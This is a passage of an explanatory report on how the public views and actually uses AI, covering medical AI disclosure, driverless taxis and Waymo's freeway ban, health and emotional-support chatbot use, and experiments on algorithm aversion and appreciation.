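The question offered only those three answers, so respondents could not say they would rather leave the matter to their doctor. People can also want more say without wanting less AI. A patient might insist that software check a scan that a tired radiologist has already examined.

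A patient's control is also different from her doctor's. In Pew's October 2026 report, respondents were generally open to medical AI if a human reviewed its work, but the clinic normally does that review. The patient may have no more influence over a recommendation her doctor approved than over one nobody checked. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose a doctor advised by a computer, which likewise kept the decision with a human but gave the patient's family no say.

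Patients can refuse AI only if they know it is being used. When Pew asked people whether any provider had used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Some of the 37% are probably mistaken. Healthcare Dive cites government figures showing that 71% of nonfederal US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, although the fastest-growing uses included billing and scheduling, which patients may not think of as care.

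Demand for disclosure depends on the task, but less than might be expected. About eight in ten adults thought a provider should tell them when AI makes a diagnosis, analyses a scan or explains lab results. Smaller majorities wanted to know when it orders a repeat prescription (64%) or schedules an appointment (56%). Few people would refuse treatment because software booked the appointment, so some seem to want to know for its own sake rather than to have a chance to object.

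White adults were the most likely to feel they had little or no say, at 60%, compared with 43% of Black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults. They were also more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know when AI makes a diagnosis. Perhaps people who expect their doctors to consult them are quicker to notice when doctors don't. Pew measured only how much say people think they have, so White patients may not actually have less.

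## Whether people act on what they tell surveys

Patients may have little say over the AI their clinic uses, but they can choose whether to hail a driverless taxi or ask a chatbot about a rash. Most Americans distrust driverless cars, yet the driverless taxi company Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, and about a third of US adults ask chatbots health questions. Most of this behaviour is nonetheless compatible with what people tell pollsters.

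### Driverless taxis

Bishop reports that 71% of US adults told Pew in February 2026 that they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. Only 5% had ever ridden in one.

Waymo can fill its cars without the majority who say they would be uncomfortable. The 23% of adults who would be at least somewhat comfortable number about 62 million, out of roughly 270 million adults in the United States. Even if a different person took each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides, the passengers would be less than 1% of that group.

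Pew also compared people who had ridden in a driverless car with people who had not. So did Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, and the market research firm J.D. Power (2024):

| Survey | Answer | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
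| J.D. Power | Confident in a self-driving vehicle | 76% | 20% |

The gaps are large, but the ride may not have caused them, because people who already felt comfortable were more likely to take one. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 7% of adults had ridden and 24.7% of all adults felt comfortable riding alone. Suppose that riding changed nobody's mind. The share of each group that had ridden would then be:

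- comfortable people: 7% × 72% ÷ 24.7% ≈ 20%
- everyone else: 7% × 28% ÷ 75.3% ≈ 2.6%

Self-selection could therefore produce the whole gap if comfortable people were about eight times as likely to take a ride. That difference is big, but riding varied about as much between other groups. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education, and people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those 65 and over.

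The ride itself probably builds some trust too. In a 2023 study by J.D. Power, 47% of riders gained trust during a ride. The firm's 2024 study found that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident, 14 points higher than non-riders in general. Non-riders in those cities may have grown used to seeing the cars, or people there may have been keener on new technology to begin with.

People who ride in a driverless car don't necessarily approve of it, either. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 28% of people who had ridden in one did not say they would be comfortable riding alone. Taking an occasional driverless taxi is also a smaller step than giving up driving. Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming for Everyone Else* describes a Gallup poll in which 65% expected driverless cars to be common within ten years, but only 19% thought they were likely to own or lease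 one in the next twenty years.

### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

If Waymo's figures are right, most people who refuse to ride in its cars are turning down a safer ride. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than similar human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles.

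On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused passenger rides on freeways in every city where it offered them, though it said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It had done the same after similar incidents in May and gradually brought the rides back from late July.

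The ban is consistent with the crash figures. A car that rarely crashes can still fail to recognise a closed lane, and injury counts leave out failures that hurt nobody. But road workers could reasonably care more about whether a car recognises a closed lane than about how safe it is on an average mile.

The suspension also shows why ride numbers are an imperfect measure of what passengers accept. A regulator and the company stopped the freeway rides, so the number of those rides would have fallen to zero even if every passenger had wanted to continue. Passengers also don't hand everything to a machine. Reimer pointed out that remote staff can step in when a car has trouble, so some passengers may be relying on those people as well as on the software.

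### Asking a chatbot about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The most common were to get information quickly (28% of all adults) and to work out what is causing symptoms (25%). Fewer used them to understand lab results (20%) or to help decide whether to see a doctor (15%). KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that a similar share, 32%, had used them for physical or mental health in the past year.

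In almost all of these uses, the AI gives advice, so the person who asked still makes the decision. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which most of the recent users did their research before or after seeing a doctor. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who asked AI about physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health information.

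Some people go further. Half of respondents in the Ohio State poll had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. That is closer to delegation, but the question didn't distinguish people who followed the AI's recommendation from people who weighed it against other information.

People who use AI for health also tend to view AI more favorably than those who don't. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned than excited. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to provide reliable health information, versus 18% of those who had not. Most people can therefore say in a poll that they distrust medical AI while a large minority uses it often and mostly likes it.

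Some of the concerned 21% may use chatbots because they would otherwise get no advice at all. When KFF asked users for their major reasons, 19% said they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the share without a provider or an appointment was 38%. People who ask a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor don't necessarily prefer the chatbot. But the most common major reason was wanting an answer quickly (65%), and 36% felt more comfortable looking up health questions in private, so many people would probably use chatbots even if doctors were affordable and easy to see.

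People's behaviour does conflict with their stated worries about privacy. In KFF's survey, 41% of health users had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and 65% of everyone who had ever done so were concerned about its privacy. Only a quarter were *very* concerned, so many may have been mildly worried and decided that an explanation of their results was worth the risk. Pollsters who ask about concern without mentioning any benefit will miss that trade-off.

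### Emotional support

Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were least willing to delegate tasks involving mental health and emotional support, yet many people already talk to chatbots about their feelings. Estimates of how many depend heavily on the question asked. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, one in ten US adults used them for emotional support in February 2026. In KFF's survey, 16% had sought information or advice on mental health and emotional wellbeing from AI in the past year, but only 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion.

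British figures are higher. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, surveyed 2,028 people about using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* reports that a third had used it this way, nearly 10% weekly and 4% daily. The word "therapy" in the headline is an overstatement, because social interaction can mean chatting for fun. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 31% for personal and emotional support, but that figure covers only regular users of language models and includes asking for help with decisions.

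These surveys count people who have ever used a chatbot in a certain way, so someone who once asked about a quarrel with her sister counts as much as someone who confides in a chatbot every night. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, examined conversations instead and found that emotional ones were a relatively small fraction of use.

Young adults are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, but also the most likely to think this does more harm than good. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots this way, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. In Pew's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people who use them for support, compared with 32% of those 65 and over.

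The 20% and the 49% could be entirely different people, since together they make up only 69% of the age group, so the figures need not indicate hypocrisy. Some users may also think that chatbots are bad for lonely people in general but fine for themselves, or use them despite thinking they do harm. Pew's published figures do not show how users answered the question about harm.

Lack of access seems to matter here too. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, although uninsured people also tend to be younger, which may explain part of the gap. The British charity Mind (2026) asked people who had used a chatbot instead of formal support, such as a doctor or counselling, why they had done so. Of these, 18% could not get formal support and 11% said the existing options did not meet their needs, but 31% preferred AI. Preference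 therefore explains at least as much of this use as necessity does.

In Britain, the share of people who say they would use AI for mental health support may be close to the share who already do. Health Tech World's *Four in 10 UK adults open to AI counselling* (2026) describes an international survey in which 41% of UK participants said they would be happy to use AI for counselling. Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a separate poll in which 37% of UK adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. In response to another question in that poll, 37% said they would not consider doing so in future, so an average across the whole public would hide both groups.

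### Experiments with money at stake

People choose whether to use chatbots, which makes it hard to tell what influences them. Experimenters can randomly assign what people see and pay them for accurate answers, so that a careless or insincere choice costs them money.

*Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports five studies in which participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. In most of the studies, participants used information from business school students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the others, they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before they chose, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group watched the model make forecasts and learned how accurate it was, another made forecasts themselves,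 a third did both, and a control group did neither.

Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the students and over 90% more for the airline passengers. Yet people were less likely to choose the model after seeing it forecast. In the first study, about two thirds of the control group chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had only watched it forecast. People who had seen it beat their own forecasts were also less likely to choose it than the control group. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

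Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their experiments, about 200 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

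weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The average weight was about 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. At those weights, someone who first guessed 140 pounds and received advice of 160 would move to 149 if it came from an algorithm and to 146 if it came from people. Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm when predicting how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another.

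The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and her colleagues' participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes. Neither did the control group in the 2015 study, and most of that group chose the model. People in the weight experiment also compared an algorithm with strangers, while most participants in the 2015 study compared one with themselves. When Logg and her colleagues had people choose which estimate to use, nearly nine in ten chose the algorithm's over another participant's, but only about two thirds chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence. Overconfidence can't explain all of it, because Dietvorst and his colleagues also found that seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was someone else's forecasts.

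How researchers describe the adviser also matters. In 2021, Yoyo Hou and Malte Jung produced both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation in experiments by changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm. People followed whichever seemed more expert. A doctor sounds more expert than "other people" guessing a weight, which may be one reason Bigman and Gray's participants preferred Dr. Jones to an equally accurate computer.

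Castelo and colleagues found that far more people clicked on an advertisement for dating advice from a human than from an algorithm, yet participants in a study by Logg and colleagues relied more on an algorithm to predict attraction. Those participants were estimating a number about strangers. People may accept a machine's estimate of whether two strangers will like each other without wanting its advice on their own love life.

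In the last experiment in *Algorithm Appreciation*, national security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This supports the suspicion that professionals who keep decisions to themselves sometimes overrate their own judgement.

These experiments involved small bonuses and questions with correct answers, so they are a poor guide to decisions about prison sentences or surgery. Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu tested surveys more directly by comparing what people said about forecasting advice with how they used it. They found in 2023 that a stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how people used the advice they received. If that holds for other tasks, surveys of preferences may be of little use in predicting how much people will rely on an AI once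 they see its answer.

### Whether familiarity softens refusal

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked a sample of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another in 2020 how far they supported autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. On a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), support in 2020 averaged 2.03 for weapons and between 2.36 and 2.41 for the other three.

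Horowitz and colleagues measured familiarity in 2020 with an index from 0 to 5, based on people's use of AI and on questions testing their knowledge of it. Moving from low to high familiarity was associated with 9% more support for autonomous vehicles, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence, but with no reliable change for weapons. Using AI seemed to matter more than understanding it, since scores on the knowledge questions did not predict support for any of the four uses. They acknowledge that the questions may have been too difficult to measure knowledge well.

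More recent figures also suggest that knowledge alone does little to raise confidence in self-driving cars. *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026) describes a J.D. Power survey in which 58% of Americans correctly defined full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but confidence had not changed.

Horowitz and colleagues also tested whether people find it easier to hand a task to a machine if they already leave it to another person. Among people who had never used a ride-hailing app, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had used one before the pandemic. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for demographics and familiarity with AI. But support for autonomous surgery was no higher than for autonomous vehicles, even though nearly everyone already leaves surgery to someone else. Unlike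 patients under anaesthetic, ride-hailing customers can end a trip or drive themselves next time.

The paper's subtitle states that familiarity breeds both trust and contempt, but the evidence for contempt is weaker. Contempt here means resistance to a machine that takes over something people are used to doing themselves. Drivers supported autonomous vehicles slightly less than people without a licence (2.37 against 2.52), but only 123 respondents had no licence, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

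Self-selection could explain these differences, as with the taxi riders, and the two samples contained different people. Researchers would learn more from a panel that interviewed the same people before and after their first driverless ride, ideally with free rides for a randomly chosen half.

The 2015 forecasting studies suggest that the result would depend on what people saw. Most passengers presumably have an uneventful ride, which should build trust. Someone who has only watched the widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass the highway patrol has seen a mistake but none of the 270 million miles. That person is in much the same position as the study participants who abandoned a good model after watching it err.

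Familiarity may also weaken some objections without changing others. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. But both groups were equally likely to want to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, as three quarters of all respondents did. Many riders were evidently willing to travel in a self-driving car even though they would have liked to be able to take control of it.

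People will have little chance to gain this kind of experience with many of the decisions they most want to keep human. A nervous passenger can try a driverless taxi for ten minutes and never use one again, but nobody can try out a prison sentence decided by a machine. Horowitz and colleagues similarly expect familiarity with AI to do little to increase support for autonomous weapons, because most people know these weapons only from films and the news.
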